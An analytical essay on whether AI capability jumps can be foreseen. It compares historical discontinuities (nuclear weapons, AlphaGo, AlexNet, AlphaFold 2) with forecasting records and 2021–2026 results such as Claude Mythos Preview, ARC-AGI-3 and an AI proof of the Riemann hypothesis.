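Google DeepMind assumes in its safety plans that it will see dangerous abilities coming. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defends this assumption by arguing that general capabilities won't jump suddenly relative to computing power, data and research effort. It doesn't claim the same about calendar time, because AI could speed up research itself. A system could therefore arrive many years ahead of trend without contradicting the paper's claim.

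The cited evidence is strongest for averages over many tasks. One study predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute of the model it was predicting. Another extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute and was off by up to 20 points.

Single tasks are less predictable, but most of the jumps Shah and colleagues found in the literature were under 50 points. They found only a few cases of models going from guessing to above 90%, including GPT-3 on MAWPS, a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 on a test chosen to trip up language models. Both models used at least about ten times the compute of their predecessors, so the rise may have been gradual, as it was for GPT-3 on addition.

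Training the same model several times can also reveal a gradual change behind an apparent jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks of different sizes on addition, several times at each size with different random starting weights. Around a certain size, some runs learned to add and others almost completely failed. As the networks grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, while the average rose more smoothly. A developer who trains only one model of each size would probably see an abrupt jump.

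Shah and colleagues admit that smoother measures, such as scoring sums digit by digit, don't settle the matter, because researchers may find them only after the jump has happened. Someone outside the company could also discover a new prompting method that suddenly makes a released model more capable. A completely new approach to AI could depart from the trend too.

The counterargument they find most convincing is that many abilities might appear together once a model can reason coherently enough. They expect such thresholds to matter little, because other technologies have them too and large jumps are still rare.

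This reply is weak, because thresholds explain some of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' sample. Aeroplanes improved gradually for years before they had the range to cross the Atlantic. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had had that range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. By the first non-stop crossing in 1919, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners, which put them about 350 years ahead of the trend. Shah and colleagues rely on AI Impacts' work for their claim that large jumps are rare, so the two are not independent evidence.

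### Years ahead in Go and in explosives

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case in the sample. According to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT in 1940, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in power per kilogram, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions.

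The number of years is large partly because earlier progress was slow. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to about twice. At that rate, an explosive a century ahead of trend would be only about 15% more powerful than expected. Go programs, by contrast, were gaining around 200 Elo points a year, so a program ten years ahead would be 2,000 points stronger than expected and should win about 99,999 of every 100,000 games against a program on trend.

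For the same reason, ten years is a very demanding threshold for AI. On the combined scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models improve each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so a model ten years ahead would be ten such steps above the trend. In 2020, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, one of Sempere's readers pointed out that even a secret $1 trillion project would be less than four years ahead at the rate AI computing was then growing. The lack of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weaker evidence of smooth progress than it seems.

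The Go and explosives figures also measure different kinds of achievement. Power per kilogram is only one feature of a bomb, and nuclear weapons did not clearly improve power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that early ones cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, or $111,000 including development, compared with about $10,500 for TNT itself. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, because they have already searched hard for small improvements. Cost per unit of explosive power is still only a proxy for a weapon's purpose, however, and *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 nuclear bombing cost about a tenth as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths.

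Elo measures how often a program wins, which is the main thing Go programmers were trying to improve. In AI Impacts' sample, the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years. The six that tracked how well a product did its main job had two such jumps in total, both of less than 100 years. AlphaGo's ten-year jump, even spread over four versions, was therefore more unusual for its kind of measure than the comparison with explosives suggests.

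## Explanations for why these results surprised people

The four results were only about one to five years ahead of trend, so the size of the advances alone doesn't explain why they surprised so many people. Most of the proposed explanations come from arguments in 2021 among people who forecast AI progress. One is that nobody had invested much in the problem until a large team arrived. Others are that a new method got past a limit of the old one, or that an important input suddenly became available. People may also remember these results only because they were surprising. Each explanation fits some of the cases but not all four.

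The arguments were mainly about how suddenly future AI will change the world, with past results used as evidence. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, among other examples. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky later continued the debate with Carl Shulman, who also studies the future of AI. They did not work out in detail what each explanation implies about size, expectation and response, but the main implications are fairly clear.

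| Explanation | Size of the jump | Who should expect it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little earlier investment | Depends on how much the effort increased | Anyone who knows the new team's budget | Rivals catch up once they spend as much |
| A new method with a higher limit | Often small at first, followed by faster progress | People working on the new method | Specialists abandon the old method |
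| A sudden gain in inputs | Depends on how much earlier teams were held back | Anyone following the supply of the input | Fast, if others can buy the same input |
| Selection and hindsight | Large, because people picked the largest of many results | Many people whom nobody quotes | No prediction |

### Little earlier investment

Christiano's rule of thumb is that a team can make giant improvements if it is big compared with everyone who worked on the problem before. If hobbyists do most of the work, a team may only need to be a bit bigger than one hobbyist. A small team in a large field might still make giant improvements by getting lucky or being much cleverer than its rivals, but this becomes less likely as the field grows.

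AlphaGo is his main example. He told Yudkowsky that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had held the records, and that even then the lead is only a few years. To predict AlphaGo Zero, a forecaster would mainly have needed to know how playing strength depends on research spending.

The reasoning is that a neglected problem still has easy improvements nobody has tried. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates a related argument about evolution with a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When it finally opens one, sales rise from almost nothing to millions. This jump was possible only because the boss had ignored an obvious step for years, though it looks like a sudden gain in ability.

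AlphaGo and GPT-3 fit this explanation well. DeepMind's Go team was much larger than any earlier one, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a bigger version of an existing model. The builders knew about the extra effort before outsiders did. The time others took to match GPT-3 also fits, since companies with large budgets did it in about a year while universities took much longer.

Secrecy can make an advance look more sudden. Christiano pointed out that a private project might do 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, so its builders would see gradual progress while everyone else would see only the final result. DeepMind's rivals did not learn that AlphaGo had beaten a professional until three months after the match.

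AlexNet doesn't fit this explanation, because three people built it with two graphics cards in a field with many established researchers. Christiano accepts this, and counts AlexNet and the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, as big wins for groups that were small relative to their fields.

### Protein folding and the boundaries of a field

Protein structure prediction is a harder test, because researchers had been competing in CASP for 24 years when DeepMind first entered and won.

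Christiano conceded that protein folding was evidence against his view, though not much. He expected DeepMind had put far more people on the problem than the other entrants. Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind had perhaps 20 deep-learning researchers working on it, and that earlier efforts had at most one to three, who were less impressive. But he thought the earlier researchers could not have come close to AlphaFold 2 even with a thousand times the computing power, because they would not have thought of DeepMind's approach.

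Both were guessing at the numbers. They agreed that copying a result is much easier than inventing it, so the near match by David Baker's group seven months later doesn't settle the question. The size and skill of DeepMind's team probably mattered more than hardware, since AlQuraishi credited good engineering with about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement. Investment therefore explains part of DeepMind's lead in protein folding, but less than it does in Go.

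A critic in the online discussion objected that almost any field looks uncrowded if someone draws its boundary narrowly enough. The Wright brothers had few rivals in building aeroplanes, but flight was a fairly crowded field because other people were building balloons and airships. Many researchers worked on protein structure and image recognition, but few had trained a network end to end to predict protein structure, and only one of the six teams in the 2012 ImageNet contest entered a deep network. After any surprise, a defender of Christiano's view can choose the narrower field and say that it was uncrowded.

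Another participant replied that the theory should predict this, since progress should be jumpy in a narrow field and smoother in a broad one, where the jumps in its parts average out. That is reasonable, but it helps forecasters only if they decide how broadly to define the field before seeing the result.

Christiano suggested that a better test would be to pick a task many people care about and see how often a little-known approach suddenly overtakes the best existing one. He thought this was rare, and guessed that for algorithms, big jumps account for about 10% of progress on such tasks. CASP and ImageNet had defined their tasks years before the surprises, so by this test AlphaFold 2 and AlexNet are both evidence against his view.

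The critic also questioned whether having more people in a field causes smoother progress. A problem that offers many small, profitable improvements can employ a lot of people, whereas few can contribute to one that needs a single difficult idea. Crowded fields might therefore progress smoothly because of the kind of problem they work on, in which case adding people to a field that advances in jumps would not make its progress smoother.

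### A new method with a higher limit

Gwern argued that progress consists of a series of S-shaped curves. Each method starts slowly, improves quickly and then levels off, so the overall trend continues only if somebody finds another method. In his view, Go programs that relied on tree search had stagnated before AlphaGo, and those without neural networks were still far weaker than human champions in 2021. Yudkowsky similarly expects methods to eventually stop benefiting from further training until someone finds a new technique.

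Gwern objected to using the trend line in ImageNet scores as evidence that deep learning was unimportant. He called this "sheer numerology". The trend implied that the older image classifiers would solve ImageNet, but it could not cause them to do so. He compared explaining progress by a trend to explaining weight gain by "calories in, calories out", which is true but doesn't identify the cause.

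He named AI Impacts as one source of such arguments, which is a little unfair, since its own calculation put AlexNet three to six years ahead of trend. People who forecast from trends also only have to believe that new methods will keep arriving at about the usual rate, not that the trend itself causes anything. One participant recalled the chip designer Jim Keller describing Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of separate S-curves. Engineers had to keep finding new techniques, yet the trend was a good forecast for decades.

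The trends did predict some of the scores well. The 30-year record of Go programs gave roughly the right date for beating a top professional, and GPT-3's score on a standard benchmark came only a year or two earlier than the trend predicted. On ImageNet, the old trend missed AlexNet in the year the method changed, when a warning would have been most valuable. An updated trend then predicted each of the next three winners to within a year. Gwern thought that extrapolating Elo made more sense than extrapolating perplexity, because Elo measures what a Go program is meant to do.

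The evidence that the old methods had reached a limit varies between cases:

- **Protein folding:** It is strongest here, because scores on the hardest proteins rose little between 2002 and 2016.
- **Go:** Progress had slowed after 2011. The weakness of pure tree search in 2021 is less convincing, since programmers had little reason to keep improving it after AlphaGo.
- **ImageNet:** It is weakest here, because the older methods kept improving until at least 2013.

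AlexNet's victory fits a variation that Christiano prefers, in which a new method usually starts out worse than the old one, improves faster and then passes it. In a large field, people notice the new method and invest in it before it passes the old one, but in a small field nobody may pay attention until afterwards. A forecaster who plots the performance of both methods can estimate when the new one will take the lead, but one who plots only the best result to date will see a jump.

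Christiano expected to disagree with Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero. He would say that it was not really above the trend for deep learning, and Yudkowsky would answer that nobody had measured that trend beforehand. Christiano said few people had a reason to measure neural networks at Go because they had played worse than traditional programs until about two years earlier. The neural-network papers of December 2014 had given some warning, at least of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui.

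The surprise at GPT-3 is harder to explain by a new method, because GPT-3's design was almost the same as GPT-2's. Gwern thought the important change was the transformer, which researchers had introduced in 2017. Before that, most language models were recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. He argued that these networks improved little when they grew beyond about 100 million weights. Without the transformer, he thought, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a giant recurrent network and seen little benefit.

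Christiano replied that nobody can observe what researchers would have done without the transformer. The transformer's central technique, attention, was already popular in recurrent networks, so another group might have developed something similar. Even if Gwern is right, the field had passed the limit three years before GPT-3. Passing it would explain how GPT-3 was possible, but the people it surprised in 2020 had already seen transformers grow and improve.

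Yudkowsky's account of AlphaFold 2 relies less on one new method. He thought DeepMind had combined many existing ideas from different parts of AI, and that only DeepMind knew how to make such a complicated combination work. This is closer to Christiano's emphasis on a strong team than either of them acknowledged. They mainly disagree about whether a comparable team elsewhere would have found the same combination.

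### A sudden gain in usable inputs

Christiano and colleagues also record Shulman's suggestion that AI is more likely to reach a milestone when technology offers an unusually easy step forward. His example was AlexNet and how neural networks moved to graphics processors. A method may work in principle but take too long to train. If a cheap new device makes training fast enough, the method can suddenly overtake its rivals, and nobody could have predicted this from the rivals' scores.

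AlexNet fits this explanation very well. Convolutional networks were two decades old, and graphics cards made it practical to train a large one. The response to AlexNet also fits, because other teams could buy the same cards.

Computing power had been growing gradually before 2012, but the gain looked sudden to vision researchers because few of them had tried to use that power. Hinton's group had followed the hardware for years and was much less surprised.

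Inputs such as computing power explain less about the other three cases than about the 2012 breakthrough. Extra hardware accounts for only part of AlphaGo's lead over other Go programs, and neither GPT-3 nor AlphaFold 2 followed a sudden increase in the supply of computing power. Before GPT-3, OpenAI had instead become willing to use so much computing power on a language model.

Shulman did not expect most milestones to come from such steps. He argued that when thousands or millions of people contribute ideas, most discoveries are too small to add much to the total. AlexNet is therefore an exception, and his explanation applies mainly to it.

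### Selection and hindsight

People who list AI surprises tend to pick results that experts got wrong. In *Isn’t this article highly susceptible to hindsight bias?*, a forum comment on an article about old AI predictions, the commenter argues that experts who were spectacularly wrong are more likely to be famous than a group that made cautious claims. The commenter admits that "hindsight bias" is not quite the right name for this. It is a selection effect, which determines whose forecasts are remembered, whereas hindsight bias changes how people remember their own forecasts.

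Selective quotation can make a group of forecasters look much less accurate than it was. Suppose 100 specialists predict when a computer will master a game. Their average is exactly right, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years. The most pessimistic forecast will typically be 12 or 13 years too late. A journalist who quotes only that forecast can truthfully report that an expert was off by more than a decade.

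The pessimists quoted about Go were more pessimistic than some of their colleagues, but their view was not a fringe one. Christiano complained that DeepMind's marketing department could always find an expert with a very bad forecast, and that finding one should not count for much. Rémi Coulom's estimate of ten years became famous, although other specialists had given four or five. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom also wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate.

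Lists of AI surprises leave out advances that people saw coming, such as those in computer chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1990, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had extended the trend in chess ratings and predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in a public match in 1996, so people could see how close it was. In 2021, Yudkowsky could not remember anyone saying that the chess trend had suddenly turned upwards. Deep Blue's victory is about as famous as AlphaGo's, but people rarely cite it as an example of AI arriving early.

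Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In August 2016, five months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Ford announced that by 2021 it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals working in a ride-hailing service. It missed that date, and in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing the technology. Yudkowsky noted that such forecasts fail partly because a car that can handle 99% of road situations has almost no commercial value.

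Self-driving cars are also a useful check on the other explanations. The companies building them had large teams, deep neural networks and powerful graphics processors, yet many progressed more slowly than they had promised. Those conditions may be necessary for some early successes, but a forecaster who relied on them would have expected self-driving cars far too soon.

Selection affects which results people talk about, but it cannot fully explain the four surprises. Vision researchers rejected papers on neural networks before 2012, then switched to neural networks within two years. CASP's organisers set up a contest category for a problem that AlphaFold 2 solved in a different way. Selection did not cause these choices, and they are evidence of real surprise because the researchers made them without knowing how things would turn out.

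Hindsight can also make a real surprise look predictable. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose intelligence triples every year on a scale that nobody can yet measure well. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its later rise from 66 to 200 completely changes society. Researchers then find the right scale and draw a smooth curve through both years. The curve is accurate, but predicting the change would have required having the scale at the time and knowing what would happen at 200.

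Hindsight can also affect which comparisons people choose. *Astral Codex Ten* calls trading favourable analogies "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky preferred comparisons to nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and Bitcoin, while Christiano preferred chess programs, ships and economic growth. Each could find enough examples to make past AI results seem to fit his own view.

### Whether surprises shrink as a field grows

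Christiano expects jumps to get smaller as a field turns into an industry, because more people look for improvements and find the easy ones sooner, making it harder for a small group to pull ahead. He thought AlexNet had been a much bigger advance than the transformer, and expected later advances to be smaller still. He said that within a few years he would be very surprised if one clever idea helped more than quadrupling spending on computing.

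Sudden increases in spending should also become rarer. A hundredfold increase is easy when it brings spending to $1 million, somewhat hard at $100 million, and possible only for the most important tasks at $10 billion.

Christiano read the original transformer paper as showing that the transformer matched earlier systems' translation quality with about 100 times less computing from English to German, and about 10 times less from English to French. He was surprised that the gains were so large and admitted that they counted against his view. A reader later recalculated them and got results ranging from no gain to a more than 300-fold gain, depending on the method. The transformer is therefore poor evidence for how large such jumps are, although it clearly became very important.

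Yudkowsky expected more large advances because he thought there were many undiscovered techniques as useful as batch normalisation. He thought few people looked for them because most researchers are paid to do work with predictable results. He also thought there were many valuable problems on which nobody had seriously tried deep learning, so another laboratory could do for them what DeepMind had done for protein folding. Christiano agreed that this could happen in neglected fields, since he claimed only that each field becomes less open to surprises as it grows.

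In a later discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky offered a counterexample from a less neglected area: EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames. He thought that, if the report was true, it contradicted Christiano's view, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into the problem. Whether he is right depends partly on whether the relevant field is Atari games in general or learning them from very little play.

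The earlier cases give mixed support to Christiano. On ImageNet, the winners after AlexNet stayed close to the new trend as more teams joined, which is what he would predict. But in protein folding, AlphaFold 2 was further ahead of trend than the first AlphaFold had been, even though rivals had caught up in between.

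## Whether later AI results surprised forecasters, 2021 to 2026

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 predicted that AI would reach two mathematics milestones three to ten years later than it did. They recorded these predictions at the time, whereas most evidence of what people expected before AlexNet or AlphaFold 2 relies on memory. Recent jumps look much smaller when measured against trends. The best documented one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was about seven months ahead of trend.

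### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first set of forecasts with the results.

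| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions, up to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

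The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until about June 2025. It passed 50% three years earlier than they expected. Steinhardt, whose group had created MATH, had found even the forecast for 2025 surprisingly high.

The timing of one paper made the 2022 miss look larger. Google published the result for its Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. The three-year figure is therefore a better measure of the surprise than the 38-point gap, since a day's delay would hardly change it.

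Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made the forecasts too narrow. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 score without that limit. They gave about a 75% chance that AI would still score lower in 2026 than Minerva did in 2022.

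One reader argued that the forecasters should have allowed for a much higher score, because researchers had tried very few models on MATH. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test on which GPT-3 later did well, the record had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. The reader admitted making this argument after the result was known, but the LAMBADA figures were available in 2021.

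Forecasts for the following year were better. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the MATH record of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU record fell at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did about as well. Steinhardt had also listed the likely sources of improvement in advance and got most of them right, although he forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

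Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, and at least part of their surprise was avoidable. Their median forecast was 72.5% in July 2022, when Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing models should already give 74.2%. They had another month to change their forecasts, but GPT-4's score was still far outside their range.

Steinhardt also changed his mind about specialists. In 2022 he guessed that a typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, partly because someone had called the MATH benchmark pointless, saying it was far too hard for AI. A year later, AI experts who had made formal predictions seemed to have done better than professional forecasters. He suspected that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, where people take less care.

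### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) and experts in subjects such as AI and climate change. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students.

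Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median expert had predicted this for 2030 and the median superforecaster for 2035, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts had given it an 8.6% probability of happening by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%.

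Some of the superforecasters' error probably came from not following the news. In their first answers about MATH, they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. Minerva scored 50% at about the time they answered. Steinhardt notes that many of them missed this result and that the AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it.

The gold result was a shock by the standard of the 2022 forecasts, but outsiders were much less surprised by the time it was close. DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard in July 2024. A later snapshot of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, taken before the 2025 result, gives a 45% chance of gold by the end of 2025.

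### Where forecasters expected too much

The same tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. General caution about technology therefore can't explain why they underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

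The image-classification forecast in Steinhardt's contest was too high. Some forecasts for 2025 were too low and others too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of predictions for that year. One participant expected AI companies' annual revenue to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. The same participant overestimated public attention to AI.

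The largest underestimates are also not fully independent. Better language models do better on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad, so a forecaster who underestimated those models would have missed all three. The results are good evidence that people underestimated language models and mathematics after 2021, but weak evidence that they underestimate AI in general.

### DeepSeek's R1

A model can cause a large reaction without being ahead of trend. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company on the US stock market.

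Investors reacted mainly to the model's cost and where it came from. DeepSeek had put the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million. If good models were that cheap, developers might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. But the figure left out earlier experiments and the price of the hardware, and DeepSeek had published it in December, a month before the shares fell. R1, which anyone could download, and DeepSeek's free app seem to have made people notice.

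The size of a market reaction mostly reflects how much people had staked on their expectations, and it is a poor measure of the technical advance. AlexNet was about four years ahead of trend, and Google paid $44 million for the company its three builders had formed. Nvidia lost more than ten thousand times that amount in market value in a day over R1, which was not ahead of trend. By then, in 2025, investors had far more money in AI.

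### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. To hack a program, an attacker must find a flaw in it and then exploit that flaw, which means working out an input that makes the program do what the attacker wants.

The estimate of seven months ahead of trend comes from a straight line through scores since early 2025 on an Epoch AI index, which combines about fifteen tests, most of them of exploitation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a step up, in a field where scores were already rising quickly.

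The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws that came to light was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. The start-up AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. As with Brundage's question about AlphaGo, nobody has separated the effect of the better system from that of the bigger budget.

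Mythos Preview's lead in general ability was similar in size. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The score rose by about 8 points, which would have taken six months at the earlier rate. Subtracting the two months that had passed puts the model about four months ahead. The eight months in the title include those two months and come from a steeper estimate of the slope. Anthropic calculated that the model was 5.8 points above a line that rose 13.6 points a year, or five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was back on the old trend line.

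In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put the chance that people had exaggerated the model's abilities at about even. He argued that the available tests did not measure the ability that worried people most, which was finding serious new flaws in important software. He also argued that a score can rise in a straight line while the practical effects jump. He suggested that people had overlooked how good AI was becoming at hacking until Mythos made them notice. If so, much of the surprise was about progress made before Mythos existed.

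The response began before the public could see the model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that the model made large cyberattacks much more likely that year. Governments and rivals reacted to AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 after the results were published, but Anthropic decided who would hear about this model first, so the speed of the response is weak evidence of how surprised outsiders were.

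### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a program can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

The rise took eight months, but nobody can say how many years ahead of trend it was, because scores close to zero give no trend to extend. MATH had a similar problem at 7%. Designers of such tests also look for tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and almost any real progress looks like a large jump. As a rough comparison, the best score on the previous version of the test rose from 3% in May 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026. If a forecaster had expected scores on the new version to take about as long to rise, the result would have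 come less than a year earlier than expected.

The 30-point gap between the setups resembles GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, where adding examples to the prompt greatly changed the size of the jump. The 70.3% figure is fairer for comparisons with other companies' models.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

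Several groups had made relevant forecasts in the previous two years. A November 2025 snapshot of Metaculus shows forecasts for isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) and for related questions. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its panel of AI experts and superforecasters for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

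| Forecasters | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 21 people | When will anyone solve the Riemann hypothesis? | December 2059 |
| Metaculus, 61 people | When will anyone solve the next Millennium problem? | September 2031 |
| Metaculus, 230 people | Will AI solve the next one? | 38% |
| LEAP, 277 experts | Will AI solve one or help substantially? | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
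| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | The same question | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |

The proof came 33 years before the date forecast on Metaculus. This is the largest miss in this section, but only 21 people contributed to the forecast, and few of them may have thought hard about it. The forecast also covered human mathematicians, so it was not only about AI.

The panel's forecasts were better than they look because of the prize rules. The Clay institute accepts a solution only after it has been published for at least two years and has won general acceptance. Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave 2027 almost no chance for this reason, and he will probably be right. For the 2030 forecast, a proof had to be published by the end of 2028. The experts gave that roughly a one-in-five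 chance, and it happened two years before the deadline. The result was a moderate surprise, though a quarter of the experts had put the chance at 50% or more.

Mayland's higher figure rested mostly on a remark by Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that DeepMind and its partners might solve one of the problems within about a year and a half. Five months later, the Clay institute's president said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. In September 2026, 20 months after Hassabis's remark, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, but the proof came from OpenAI. Quanta Magazine called it by far the most important proof AI had yet produced.

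By November 2026, mathematicians who followed the news had plenty of warning that AI could produce major results. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős that AI disproved in May, the Navier–Stokes proof, and hundreds of smaller results that OpenAI released in October. News about the Riemann hypothesis had been less encouraging. When Claude made an advance on the distribution of prime numbers some months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* describes a direct attempt that failed but led a mathematician to a different result.

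Mathematicians accepted the proof very quickly. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it the next day. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem that people had solved before, came more than seven years after the proof was published. Press coverage was also quick, with Euronews publishing *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) three days after the announcement.

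Understanding the proof will take longer, because it would fill about 60,000 pages and Alpöge released no readable version. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Yates compared the event to AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which struck professionals as alien and turned out to be strong. De Toffoli and Duede don't accept the result as a real proof because they think a proof has to give people insight. Their objection is about the result's value and doesn't suggest that they had expected AI to get this far.

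Nobody can calculate how many years ahead of trend a result came when the problem is either solved or unsolved. It is more useful to ask when people would have solved it without AI. Landymore reports that another mathematician, who had worked on the hypothesis for more than a decade, released his own proof of under 1,000 pages early because of Anthropic's announcement. If the proof holds up, AI brought the answer forward by very little, and the forecasters who said 2059 had underestimated human mathematicians as well as AI.

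### Smaller jumps or a steeper trend

Seven months is much shorter than AlexNet's four years or AlphaFold 2's five, but each month represents more progress when the trend is steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures since 2023. In the best-fitting curve, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models.

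*METR Time Horizons* reports a similar change on a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. By early 2026, that length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the new rate is about 2.1 times the old one.

If progress is now two to three times as fast, a seven-month lead is equivalent to 14 to 21 months at the earlier pace. That would make Mythos Preview's lead similar to GPT-3's, which was one or two years, and much smaller than AlexNet's or AlphaFold 2's. Progress would have to be about seven times as fast for seven months to match AlexNet's four years. Faster progress therefore explains part of the drop from years to months, but on these figures the recent jump was also smaller. These comparisons are rough because hacking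 and image recognition are different tasks, and the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, 13 months, would be equivalent to as much as 39 months at the earlier pace.

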